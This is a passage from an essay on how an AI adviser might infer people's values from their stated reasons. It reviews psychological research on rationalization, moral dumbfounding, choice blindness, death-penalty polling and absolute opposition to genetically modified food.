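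Labels are very useful where someone can provide them. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a model on examples of behaviour labelled with the goals behind them. In simulated robot tasks, it learned to infer goals from even very poor demonstrations, as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, the method requires new behaviour to be of the same kind as in the training examples, and the goals in those examples must be known. Researchers can specify a robot arm's goal, but they have no dataset of voters whose true values are known.

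Without labels, developers have to choose a model of how people behave. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in this model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

Safer assumptions about how people choose let a system learn less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If a system assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice eventually disappears, it can learn their favourite act in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. It can learn more if it assumes that they choose better options more often, according to an exact formula like Jeon and colleagues'. But real people don't follow the formula exactly, because they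 would have to know exactly how good each option was.

Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on Armstrong's article that an adviser might need fewer assumptions if it compared what people do with what they approve of. People's actions and their approval reflect the same underlying preferences but are often subject to different biases, so a difference between them is a sign of bias. If Ben votes in anger and later disapproves of having done so, his adviser has evidence of bias that the vote alone could not provide. It still has to decide whether the vote or the disapproval was biased. Martin thinks approval is typically less biased, or at least differently biased, but accepts that some labelling would still be necessary.

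These modest assumptions don't settle whether Ben's readiness to ignore evidence about deterrence is a conviction or just stubbornness. Someone who thinks only deterrence can justify executions will tend to call it an error, while a believer in retribution will call it a conviction. If the adviser adopts either judgment, it takes a side on capital punishment.

The adviser could let Ben decide, but his answer might depend on how it asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Still, the adviser can show Ben that it has recorded his support as 5 + 1 and ask whether it was right to treat the 5 as conviction. If he says that he is only being stubborn and wishes he weren't, it should stop counting those points as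 a reason to vote against repeal.

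## Whether stated reasons produce the values they justify

The adviser's estimate of Ben relied on two invented numbers, a 0.8 probability that he would mention deterrence if his support for the death penalty rested on it, and a 0.4 probability if it did not. Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence on how far apart such probabilities are. In many of their experiments, they influence someone's judgment without their knowledge and then ask them to explain it.

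### Stockings, teachers and job applicants

The classic argument against taking people's explanations at face value is *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

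Another experiment is closer to Ben's case. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, although these were the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected their opinion of his accent, and tended to get cause and effect backwards, thinking that the accent had made them dislike him.

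Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people seldom observe the causes of their judgments and instead infer a likely cause from common beliefs about why people judge as they do. In a third experiment, students rated a job applicant after reading a file whose details the experimenters varied. The students were mostly wrong about which details had affected how much they liked her, but they were accurate about what had affected their view of her intelligence. People who had only heard the experiment described made much the same guesses. Common beliefs gave the correct answer about intelligence because most people know that good grades make an applicant look clever.

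If this is right, Ben can explain why he favours executions little better than a neighbour who knows him well. But the stockings experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. No shopper would offer a pair's place in the row as a reason for buying it, so the experiment shows only that people overlook influences they would not count as reasons. The things they do mention, such as softness, may still affect what they buy.

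### Judgments that outlast their reasons

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, tested moral judgments more directly by removing people's reasons and seeing whether the judgments disappeared too. They interviewed 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, a sister and brother, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret. The experience makes them feel closer.

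The researchers had written the story to rule out harm. The interviewer played devil's advocate, reminding students who mentioned inbreeding that the siblings had used contraception, and telling those who predicted suffering that neither sibling had suffered. The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was all right rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". The students made far fewer of these unsupported declarations about a more ordinary dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife.

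In 2001 Jonathan Haidt built these results into a general theory, the *social intuitionist model*. According to Haidt, a moral judgment usually begins as an intuition, a quick feeling that something is right or wrong. Reasoning comes afterwards, and people use it mainly to justify the judgment to others. Reasons can still influence judgments, but mostly the listener's. Ann's argument might give Ben a new intuition about executions, but Ben would rarely argue himself out of an intuition in private. On this theory, Ben says "It deters murder" to justify his view to his friend, and the adviser should not expect that reason to explain where his view came from.

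The interviews alone don't establish that much. A student who cannot defend a judgment today might have formed it for good reasons years ago and forgotten them. The students may also have had reasons that the interview led them to drop. A later group of researchers set out to test this second possibility.

### What the students actually believed

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that readers accept the story's assurance that nobody came to harm. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

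The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. These students picked their reasons from a list and could add their own. The interviewer reminded them of the contraception and the secrecy and said it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 who heard this argument changed their minds, but they withdrew most of their reasons, leaving an average of 0.28, down from about two. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

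The students appeared dumbfounded, but when the researchers asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that there would be no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. Some had withdrawn the objection that the siblings *could* have been hurt, which the interviewer's argument did not address, since an act can be reckless even if it causes no harm, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

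In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for their verdict. They surveyed 53 students three times over a semester, asking first for a verdict on the siblings and four weeks later about the students' beliefs and principles. Only 14 students believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if it harms nobody. Four of the 14 had nevertheless said that the siblings' behaviour was not all right. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict and another changed her principle. A third explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of the 53.

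These are small samples of American undergraduates, but they are strong evidence that the original interviews counted people as having no reasons when they did have some. It is less clear that those reasons produced the judgments. Students who doubted that the relationship would survive were much more likely to disapprove, while disgust did not predict disapproval once the researchers controlled for these doubts. However, Royzman and colleagues accept that people who think an act is wrong may quickly infer that it must be harmful. A student could have recoiled from the story first and formed her doubts a moment later, in which case her reason would be sincere but would not be the source of her judgment.

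### A stricter test of whether a reason is the real one

The dispute was partly about a study from 2000 that, as *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) noted, had never been directly replicated or published in a peer-reviewed journal. Dumbfounding was much less common in the 2017 paper's own interviews than the famous account suggests. Participants admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases, and fell back on declarations such as "it's just wrong" in another 9%.

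In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied to Royzman's group that agreeing with a reason is poor evidence of having acted on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. When his friend John adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, Pat says "Yeah exactly!", but he had already decided to stay at home.

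They therefore credited someone with a reason only if the person both agreed with it and mentioned it when explaining their verdict in their own words. Later they also tested for consistency. They reasoned that anyone who condemned the siblings because the act might cause harm should also object to other risky activities, so they asked about boxing and contact sports. They counted as dumbfounded any participant who chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" after reading the counterarguments.

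The researchers excluded everyone they credited with a reason, and each cell in the table shows how many of the remaining people chose that answer.

| Whom the researchers excluded | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Anyone who agreed with a relevant principle (the 2015 rule) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 (11%) |
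| Only those who had also stated it themselves | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As above, but harm counted only if they also applied it to sports | – | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The 2015 rule clearly credits people with too many reasons. In the first study, 22 people said the siblings did nothing wrong, but 12 of them had agreed with a principle that was supposed to explain why someone would condemn what the siblings did. Those 12 were not using the principle to judge Julie and Mark.

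The sports test, by contrast, seems too demanding. Only one of the 111 people in the second study passed it. But someone can consistently accept boxing, where adults train for a known risk, and still think that siblings should not risk harming their family for one night's amusement. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm. The third row is probably the fairest count, and by that measure dumbfounding does occur but is uncommon. In the largest study, about three-quarters of the people who still called the act wrong said they could give a valid reason.

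### Defending the opposite answer

People's ability to give a reason for a choice means little if they can give one for anything. Researchers have tested this by giving people something other than what they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

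Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some participants rated general principles and others rated issues then in the news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned over the first page of the survey, which was on a clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board and uncovered new versions with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

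The experimenters asked the participants to read some of their answers aloud, including the reversed ones, and explain them. Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually assuming they had misread the question, and 69% of participants left at least one uncorrected. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged which position each explanation supported. Based on the judgements all three shared, 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. The arguments also matched the reversed answers in strength, so a person with a mild opinion gave a mild defence of the opposite one.

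People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the switch. Politically active people were better at it, but only on issues in the news. People noticed more often when their original answer was extreme, but even at the ends of the scale they missed nearly a third of the switches.

This is the most worrying result so far for a value learner. An interviewer who arrived after the page was turned would have heard a coherent, sincere argument for surveillance from someone who had opposed it minutes earlier. Still, the undetected answers were on average only 2.2 points from neutral. Surveillance has benefits and drawbacks, and a person who leans slightly one way probably knows honest arguments for the other. Participants who defended the wrong answer may have reported considerations they did care about but got the balance between them wrong.

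The result also poses a problem for Haidt's account. If a gut feeling had produced the original answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong when the participant read it aloud. Hall and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that deliberation and argument matter more to moral judgment than theories based on feeling allow.

### Whether reasons change the judgment

If reasons produce moral judgments, giving people new reasons should sometimes change their minds. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then choose again. Reasons for the other option made people somewhat more likely to switch, but most kept their first choice whichever reasons they read. Participants also judged the reasons supporting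 their first choice to be better.

This could mean that the participants didn't base their first decision on reasons, or that they had already thought of most of the reasons. Someone who has decided by weighing five deaths against one should not change her mind when an experimenter mentions the five deaths again. Her higher opinion of the reasons on her own side is also ambiguous, because people who decide by weighing reasons normally choose the side whose reasons they find better.

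Rehren (2020) studied people whose moral judgments had changed between one occasion and another, and found that reasons did not easily explain the changes. Some of the changes may just be noise, since a person who is nearly undecided can answer differently on two days without having reconsidered anything.

Some evidence, however, suggests that thinking about reasons can change moral judgments. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski in which thinking about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas made participants' judgments more sensitive to moral norms. The researchers did not control which reasons participants thought about.

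### When the moral view comes first

In 2015, Nebraska legislators overrode their governor's veto and banned the death penalty. Supporters of the ban said that executions were immoral and did not deter crime. The governor said that executions were consistent with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto point out in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that each side's moral view conveniently matched its view of the practical effects, so neither had to admit a conflict between the two.

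Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, investigated whether people bring their factual beliefs into line with their moral views. In one survey, they asked 1,567 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* describes the respondents as visitors to Haidt's website, so they were not a random sample. Respondents said whether each policy was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, and then what they thought its consequences were. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected from it.

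The pattern held even for the footbridge dilemma, an invented case in which a bystander can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people by pushing a large man in front of it. People who thought it wrong to push him also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more.

A survey cannot show whether people's moral judgments or their beliefs about consequences came first. People may condemn executions because they think executions do no good, as their stated reasons imply. In an experiment, Liu and Ditto measured participants' beliefs about capital punishment before and after giving them an essay arguing that it was either right or wrong in itself. The essays did not mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other practical effect. Participants who read that executions were morally right came to approve of them more and to believe that they had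 greater benefits and fewer drawbacks. The essay arguing that executions were wrong had the opposite effects.

These readers had learned nothing about deterrence, but their opinion of it changed. Some of them may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for, or assumed that a policy with a good moral case would also have a good practical one. In either case, their belief in deterrence followed from their moral view. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use "factualization" for the general process of building factual-sounding justifications for moral evaluations. People may not see this as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports that people often treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing what the evidence doesn't support.

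The experiment does not rule out influence in the other direction. Liu and colleagues think that beliefs and moral feelings adjust to each other until they fit, so someone who became convinced that executions save lives might come to see them as more just. Ben could have picked up his belief in deterrence and his approval of executions together, each making the other easier to hold, in which case neither simply produced the other.

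### A 2026 test with written explanations

Most of these experiments use influences that people cannot see or would not admit to. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a visible one. Each of 2,159 participants judged two of 135 real quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, and rated their own confidence. Some participants then saw how the forum's users had divided, some saw how certain each side had sounded, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. All participants then judged the quarrels again and could explain in writing why they had changed or kept their answers.

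Seeing how the forum had divided raised the proportion of judgments that weakened from 5.3% in the control group to 15.9%. A judgment weakened if the participant changed the verdict or lost confidence in it. When participants saw only the division, 32% of their explanations mentioned it. When they saw only how certain each side was, 24% mentioned the certainty of people who agreed with them and 17% mentioned the certainty of people who disagreed.

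Participants' explanations broadly matched the measured effects. The division of opinion was most strongly associated with changes of judgment, and participants mentioned it most. Those who wrote that they didn't care what other people thought had almost always kept their original judgment. These explanations were much more accurate than those of the stocking shoppers, none of whom mentioned what had influenced them.

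The 32% does not measure honesty or self-knowledge. Most participants did not change their answers, so many of those who failed to mention the division may have had nothing to report. Chen and colleagues also warn that the explanations were optional and cannot show how any given person reasoned. Participants were explaining a small revision they had made seconds after seeing the information, not their first verdict, the source of which is unknown.

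### Which reasons to believe

An adviser can trust a stated reason most when the person could see the factor they cite, the factor plainly bears on the decision, and nobody was pressing them to defend themselves. If Miriam says she got vaccinated to avoid the flu, the adviser should generally believe her. None of these experiments tested a choice quite like hers, but the students who knew what had made an applicant seem intelligent were in a similar position, as were the Reddit participants.

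The adviser learns much less from a person's reasons when the options are nearly equal or the person has hardly thought about the question, because they might have defended the other answer just as well. For any kind of judgment, the adviser learns very little from what people leave out. A voter who doesn't mention that a candidate's name came first on the ballot may still have chosen the candidate because of it.

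With taboos, the adviser has to avoid a different error. Someone who says "I just know it's wrong" may have reasons that they find hard to express or think they are not allowed to give. Royzman's students revealed theirs when asked what they believed would happen to the siblings. The adviser could also ask about beliefs separately instead of arguing with each reason in turn.

Ben's reason deserves particular suspicion because it is a factual claim supporting a moral position on a divisive issue. If approving of executions makes people more inclined to believe that they deter murder, then people whose support does not rest on deterrence will cite it nearly as often as those whose support does. Suppose the adviser therefore raises its estimate of the probability that Ben would cite deterrence even if his support did not rest on it from 0.4 to 0.7. After hearing his reason, it should be only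 53% confident that his support rests on deterrence, compared with 67% under the earlier estimate and 50% if he had said nothing. Both estimates are invented, but the essay experiment is a good reason to think that the true figure is on the high side.

The same discount applies to Ann, who gives the same reason. But the experiments concern where judgments come from, over minutes or weeks. A reason that played no part in producing her support may have come to sustain it since, which is consistent with Cushman's defence of rationalization.

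## What people say they would want if the fact were false

An adviser that gives less weight to Ben's stated reason must rely more on his other remark, that he would favour executions even if they deterred nobody. Pollsters have asked many Americans much the same question. Psychologists have asked a broader version about genetically modified food, and they disagree about what the answers mean.

### Executions that deter nobody

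When the psychologists Ellsworth and Ross surveyed opinion on the death penalty in 1974, 93% of its supporters believed that it deterred murder better than life imprisonment. If their support depended on that belief, most of them should have been willing to give up the death penalty if the belief were false.

Gallup asked supporters of the death penalty whether they would still favour it if it did not lower the murder rate. In their 1994 review, Ellsworth and Gross report that 72% said they would in 1985, 73% in 1986 and 69% in 1991. Zeisel and Gallup found that the same supposition reduced support among the public as a whole from 71% to 55%.

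The two sets of figures are consistent, although the first seems to show that deterrence hardly matters and the second that it matters a good deal. If 71 people in every 100 favour the death penalty and 72% of those would keep their view, 51 remain. The other four could be people who were opposed or undecided at first and answered differently the second time, or the polls may have differed slightly. By either measure, roughly a quarter of supporters would no longer favour the death penalty. In a state where 60% favoured it, a loss in the same proportion as Zeisel and Gallup's would cut support to about 46%, and Ben's side could lose the referendum.

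### Supporters who never mentioned deterrence

Ben gave deterrence as his reason, but most supporters don't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that about 70% of them are like him. *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty* (Gross, 1998) reports that half the supporters in a 1991 Gallup poll justified the death penalty as "a life for a life", and 19% said that it stops a murderer from killing again. Only 13% cited deterrence, although most supporters believed in it. Someone who favours executions as retribution, and also expects them to prevent murders, can stop believing in deterrence and still have her reason for supporting them.

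To count the Bens, we would need to know how the 13% answered Gallup's other question, which the totals don't show. Suppose both 1991 results describe the same 100 supporters, of whom 13 cite deterrence and 69 would keep their view without it. The table shows the two extreme possibilities.

| | Everyone who cites deterrence is like Ann | Everyone who cites deterrence is like Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cites deterrence, would keep the view | 0 | 13 |
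| Cites deterrence, would not say so | 13 | 0 |
| Does not cite it, would keep the view | 69 | 56 |
| Does not cite it, would not say so | 18 | 31 |

Even in the first column, 18 people who did not mention deterrence also did not say they would support executions if they did not deter crime. Some may just be unsure. Others may rely on deterrence more than their stated reason suggests, perhaps because "a life for a life" came to mind first. An adviser that recorded only their stated reasons would expect them to ignore a study on deterrence that might change their votes.

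Most opponents of the death penalty would also keep their view if executions turned out to deter murder, according to Ellsworth and Gross. This is consistent, because opponents rarely cite a lack of deterrence as their reason. A woman who opposes executions because she thinks the state should never kill a prisoner has no reason to change her mind when she hears that executions deter murder.

Other polls suggest that few people see executions mainly as a way of fighting crime. In 1981, when 35% of those polled cited deterrence as a basis for their support, only 5% in another survey named the death penalty as the best way to reduce crime. In 1994, 22% named more police and 9% named the death penalty. If preventing murder were most supporters' chief aim, we might expect them to think of executions more often when asked how to reduce crime, although people can consistently believe that executions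 deter some murderers and that police deter more.

Gross also compares support for the death penalty with belief that it deters murder. About 60% of Americans held that belief from 1972 to 1990, but only 51% did in 1991 and 45% in 1997. Yet support stayed between 70% and 76% in every General Social Survey, a large national poll, from 1982 to 1996. Stable totals can hide changes in both directions. Some people may have stopped supporting executions when they stopped believing in deterrence, while others may have come to support them out of alarm about crime. In a 1996 poll, 75% of respondents wrongly thought crime was rising.

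The figures in Cerda's 2026 report avoid part of this difficulty because both come from one survey, in which 66% of adults favour the death penalty and 59% doubt that it deters. Even if everyone who did not favour it were among the 59%, that would leave 25% of adults, or about 38% of supporters, who favour it and think it does not deter. These people do not have to imagine that executions fail to deter, because they already think so. Their answers show that people can support executions without believing in deterrence. However, many of them may never have held that belief, so their answers do not show that support would survive losing it.

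### Saying which side you are on

A death penalty supporter who tells Gallup she would keep her view even if executions saved no lives may have thought carefully about that possibility, or she may have taken the question as another chance to say she is for the death penalty. Ellsworth and Gross observed that most Americans know which side they are on and will say so in answer to almost any question that seems to be about the death penalty. Gross compares being for the death penalty to being a Republican or a Red Sox fan.

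An experiment by the Survey Research Center at Berkeley in 1994 supports this. Interviewers asked everyone whether they favoured the death penalty, but varied the introduction. Some first heard that executions give criminals "an eye for an eye", some heard that the penalty discriminates against minorities and the poor, some heard both arguments, and some heard neither. Support was between 78% and 82% in all four groups. Changes of wording can make a large difference on other subjects, such as foreign policy.

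When William Bowers and his colleagues asked people in several states whether they would prefer life imprisonment with no chance of release, support for the death penalty dropped sharply in every state. It dropped further if the prisoner would also have to work to earn money for the victim's family. Richard Dieter found the same in a national poll. The size of the drop is uncertain because, as Gross points out, the questions were forcefully worded and the interviewers kept asking as they made the alternative more attractive. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

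Still, the result shows a gap in Gallup's question, which has people assume that executions lack one benefit but doesn't specify what punishment would replace them. One supporter might imagine murderers leaving prison after ten years, and another might imagine them dying there. The two could answer differently while caring about the same things.

### A ban whatever the benefits

Gallup asked people to set aside one fact, but researchers who study *protected values*, which people say they will not trade for anything else, ask them to set aside nearly all the facts at once. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about their consequences. In *How serious are expressions of protected values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner give the example of people who think no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an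 old-growth forest.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin adapted Baron and Spranca's questions for a 2013 American survey, which they reported in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016). Genetically modified food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered. The scientific consensus is that genetically modified crops are no more dangerous to eat than other crops, and some could do a lot of good. Golden rice, for instance, contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, which many poor people lack.

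Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about "genetically engineering plants and animals". The first was "I do not oppose this." The second was "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks ..." The third was that allowing a little is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and the fourth was that genetic engineering would be wrong "even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong."

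The survey's main results rest on the first two statements. The researchers dropped 56 people who agreed with both, which makes no sense. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64%) were opposed, and 366 of those opponents (71%) would prohibit genetic engineering whatever the risks and benefits. A value that someone says they hold whatever the consequences is called *consequence-insensitive*. *Absolute Opposition to GM*, a supplement to the survey, reports that the researchers would have counted about half the sample as absolute opponents, rather than 46%, if they had used the third or fourth statement instead.

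A later survey of 1,599 people, reported in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), found even higher proportions of consequence-insensitive opponents: 93.1% in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States. The key statement was the same as before, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025). The researchers also added two statements about money, including "I am offended by the idea of putting a monetary price on allowing this". Compared with other opponents, consequence-insensitive opponents were more likely to show such signs of a protected value, less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it.

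The survey was published later, but its answers probably date from 2019 or earlier, because almost identical proportions appear in slides for a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*.

The 71% of American opponents in the first survey is close to Gallup's 72% of death penalty supporters, but Gallup's supporters said only that they would still favor the death penalty without one of its benefits. They may still have been counting on others, such as keeping murderers off the streets. Opponents of genetic engineering who agreed with the second statement said that no benefit, however large, would make them allow it. If they meant this literally, they would ban a crop that ended world hunger and had only trivial risks.

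### What people meant by "no matter"

In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein doubt that opponents of genetically modified food mean it when they say they would oppose it no matter how great the benefits. They ask readers whether child prostitution should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits". Almost everyone will say yes and be unable to imagine what the benefits could be, yet they condemn child prostitution because it harms children. Similarly, opponents of modified food tend to believe that it causes disease and damages the environment, and they may be unable to imagine a version that doesn't.

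The comparison is good, but it leaves out half of the original statement. Scott and colleagues' participants also had to suppose that the risks were minor, whereas readers who think about child prostitution can still assume that it harms children terribly. The comparison does not explain why a participant who took the supposition about risks seriously would still want a ban, so it matters how many participants took it seriously.

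Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data. Of the factors the researchers examined, the harm that absolute opponents expected was the best predictor of how strictly they wanted to regulate modified food, and it was a somewhat better predictor for them than for other people. Expected harm should not have predicted this if absolute opponents really ignored consequences. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the weight for perceived risk was 0.56 among absolute opponents, while the weight for disgust, which Scott and colleagues had emphasised, was 0.08.

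From these weights, Gray and Schein calculate that perceived harm explains over 30 times as much of the variation as disgust does. This ratio is too high, because they get it by squaring the weights, which is accurate only if the two factors are uncorrelated, and *Absolute Opposition to GM* reports a correlation of 0.44 between them. After a correction, perceived harm would still explain much more than disgust. But an opponent may also have first believed that genetic engineering is wrong and then come to see it as dangerous, as Liu and Ditto's readers did with the death penalty. In that case perceived harm would correlate just as strongly with opposition, but removing the belief in danger might not remove the opposition.

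A study of American undergraduates gives a different reason to think that absolute opponents are worried about consequences. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students how they reacted to things like mouldy leftovers and a stranger's sores. Three weeks after answering these questions for the second time, the students said how far they agreed with restrictions on modified food "no matter how great" its benefits. Students who had called the mould and sores "disgusting" were more likely to agree, as Scott and colleagues would expect. Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite did not predict agreement, but feeling "creeped out" did. People feel creeped out when they sense a threat that they can't identify. The same students also tended to favour absolute restrictions on nuclear power and stem cell research. Someone with a vague fear of new technology might say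 that no known benefit could justify it because they expect dangers nobody has found yet.

Royzman and co-authors then tested how people understood the question. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports five studies in which most apparent absolutists misunderstood the key statement, could not give a valid answer to it, or both. When the researchers clarified the statement and screened out people who could not validly answer it, the proportion of absolutists fell to nearly zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world where modified food was safe and useful, and a majority said they would welcome it there.

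This is the strongest evidence against taking the surveys literally. Readers of the Julie and Mark story similarly never believed that the siblings would come to no harm. The figure of nearly zero, though, leaves out people who cannot imagine safe modified food. Excluding them from a count of absolutists is reasonable, because they cannot tell us what they would want if the food were safe, but they may also be among the people least likely to accept evidence that it is. An adviser predicting their votes should not assume they are open to persuasion just because their answers to the hypothetical question were invalid.

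Some opponents may have understood the statement but had reasons it did not mention. Hicks (2016), in *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*, suggests that they might object to large companies taking most of the benefits while farmers and consumers bear the risks, or to industry controlling decisions that ought to be democratic. Larger total benefits would not answer either objection. Both still depend on facts, however. For example, a crop that a public institute developed and gave away to poor farmers might satisfy the first. Such opponents are insensitive to the consequences described in the question but can still respond to other evidence.

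Hicks also complained that Scott and colleagues had looked for absolutism only among opponents. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) later looked for it among supporters too, in a German survey of 636 people reported in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*. They gave supporters a mirror image of each statement shown to opponents, including one that genetic engineering of food plants should be allowed "regardless of how great the risks" and how small the benefits. Opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 of their three statements and supporters with 1.42 of theirs.

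Opponents were more absolute than supporters, even among people whose views were equally strong. But probably not everyone was stating an unconditional rule. Opponents who said they only tended towards opposition, the mildest point on the scale, still agreed with nearly two of the three statements on average. And two-thirds of all opponents thought it acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it would kill one worker instead of five, which suggests that they consider consequences when these are clear.

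### Rules with exceptions

Another way to test an absolute rule is to ask the person who holds it to look for an exception. Baron and Leshner did this with people who had said that certain things should never be allowed. According to a summary in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, fewer people expressed a protected value after trying to imagine cases in which a trade-off would be acceptable. The researchers called such values "strong opinions, weakly held".

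Suppose a man says that nobody should ever cut down an ancient forest. When someone asks him for exceptions, he thinks of a fire that will destroy the whole forest unless the fire service fells a strip of it. His rule was not absolute, but he is no more willing than before to sell the forest for timber. He was thinking of loggers when he said "never", and his answer was a good guide to the choices he was likely to face. For someone else, the same exercise could reveal that the rule had only ever been a slogan. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, thinks that reflection can weaken some values because people have bundled them with false beliefs.

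Reading other people's arguments seems to have less effect. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues asked 355 online workers to rate ten arguments for genetic modification, including that it could prevent blindness and help end world hunger. About half saw the arguments before answering the questions about absolute opposition, and the rest saw them after. Absolute opponents made up 35% of those who answered the questions first and 29% of those who read the arguments first. Chance could easily explain the difference, although a study of this size could also have missed a modest effect.

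The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Baron and Leshner's participants had to find a case that they themselves would accept, while the online workers were given arguments that they could reject. Opponents rated even the best of these arguments below the middle of the scale. A person who believes that modified crops are dangerous, for example, can read that the crops prevent blindness and not believe it.

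### Putting the question to Ben

The adviser can use these surveys to replace one of its invented numbers, the even odds it began with. Suppose, as before, that people say "I'd keep it anyway" with probability 0.3 if their support rests on deterrence and 0.9 if it does not. If *p* is the share of supporters who depend on deterrence, the share who say they would keep their view should be:

*0.3p + 0.9(1 − p)*

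Setting this equal to Gallup's 72% gives *p* = 0.3, so the adviser should start out 30% confident, rather than 50%, that Ben's support rests on deterrence. Under the adviser's later, more sceptical assumption, people whose support rests on deterrence cite it only slightly more often than other supporters, by a ratio of 8 to 7. After hearing both of Ben's remarks, the adviser would then be 14% confident, compared with 28% if it had started at 50%.

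The result depends on how well people predict their own reactions. If half of the people whose support for the death penalty depends on deterrence would say it didn't, the same poll implies that *p* is 0.45. Polls cannot settle how accurate these predictions are, but experiments that give people real information can. Some of these experiments test Justice Thurgood Marshall's hypothesis that informed citizens would reject the death penalty.

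The adviser can also ask a better question than the friend did, one that names the alternative and makes it harder for Ben to just declare his side. It could ask, "Suppose life without parole prevented exactly as many murders as execution does. Would you vote for repeal?" Whatever he answers, it should then ask what he was picturing. Ben might admit he had assumed that the electric chair would still scare a few killers. If so, he has not yet said what he would want if it scared none.

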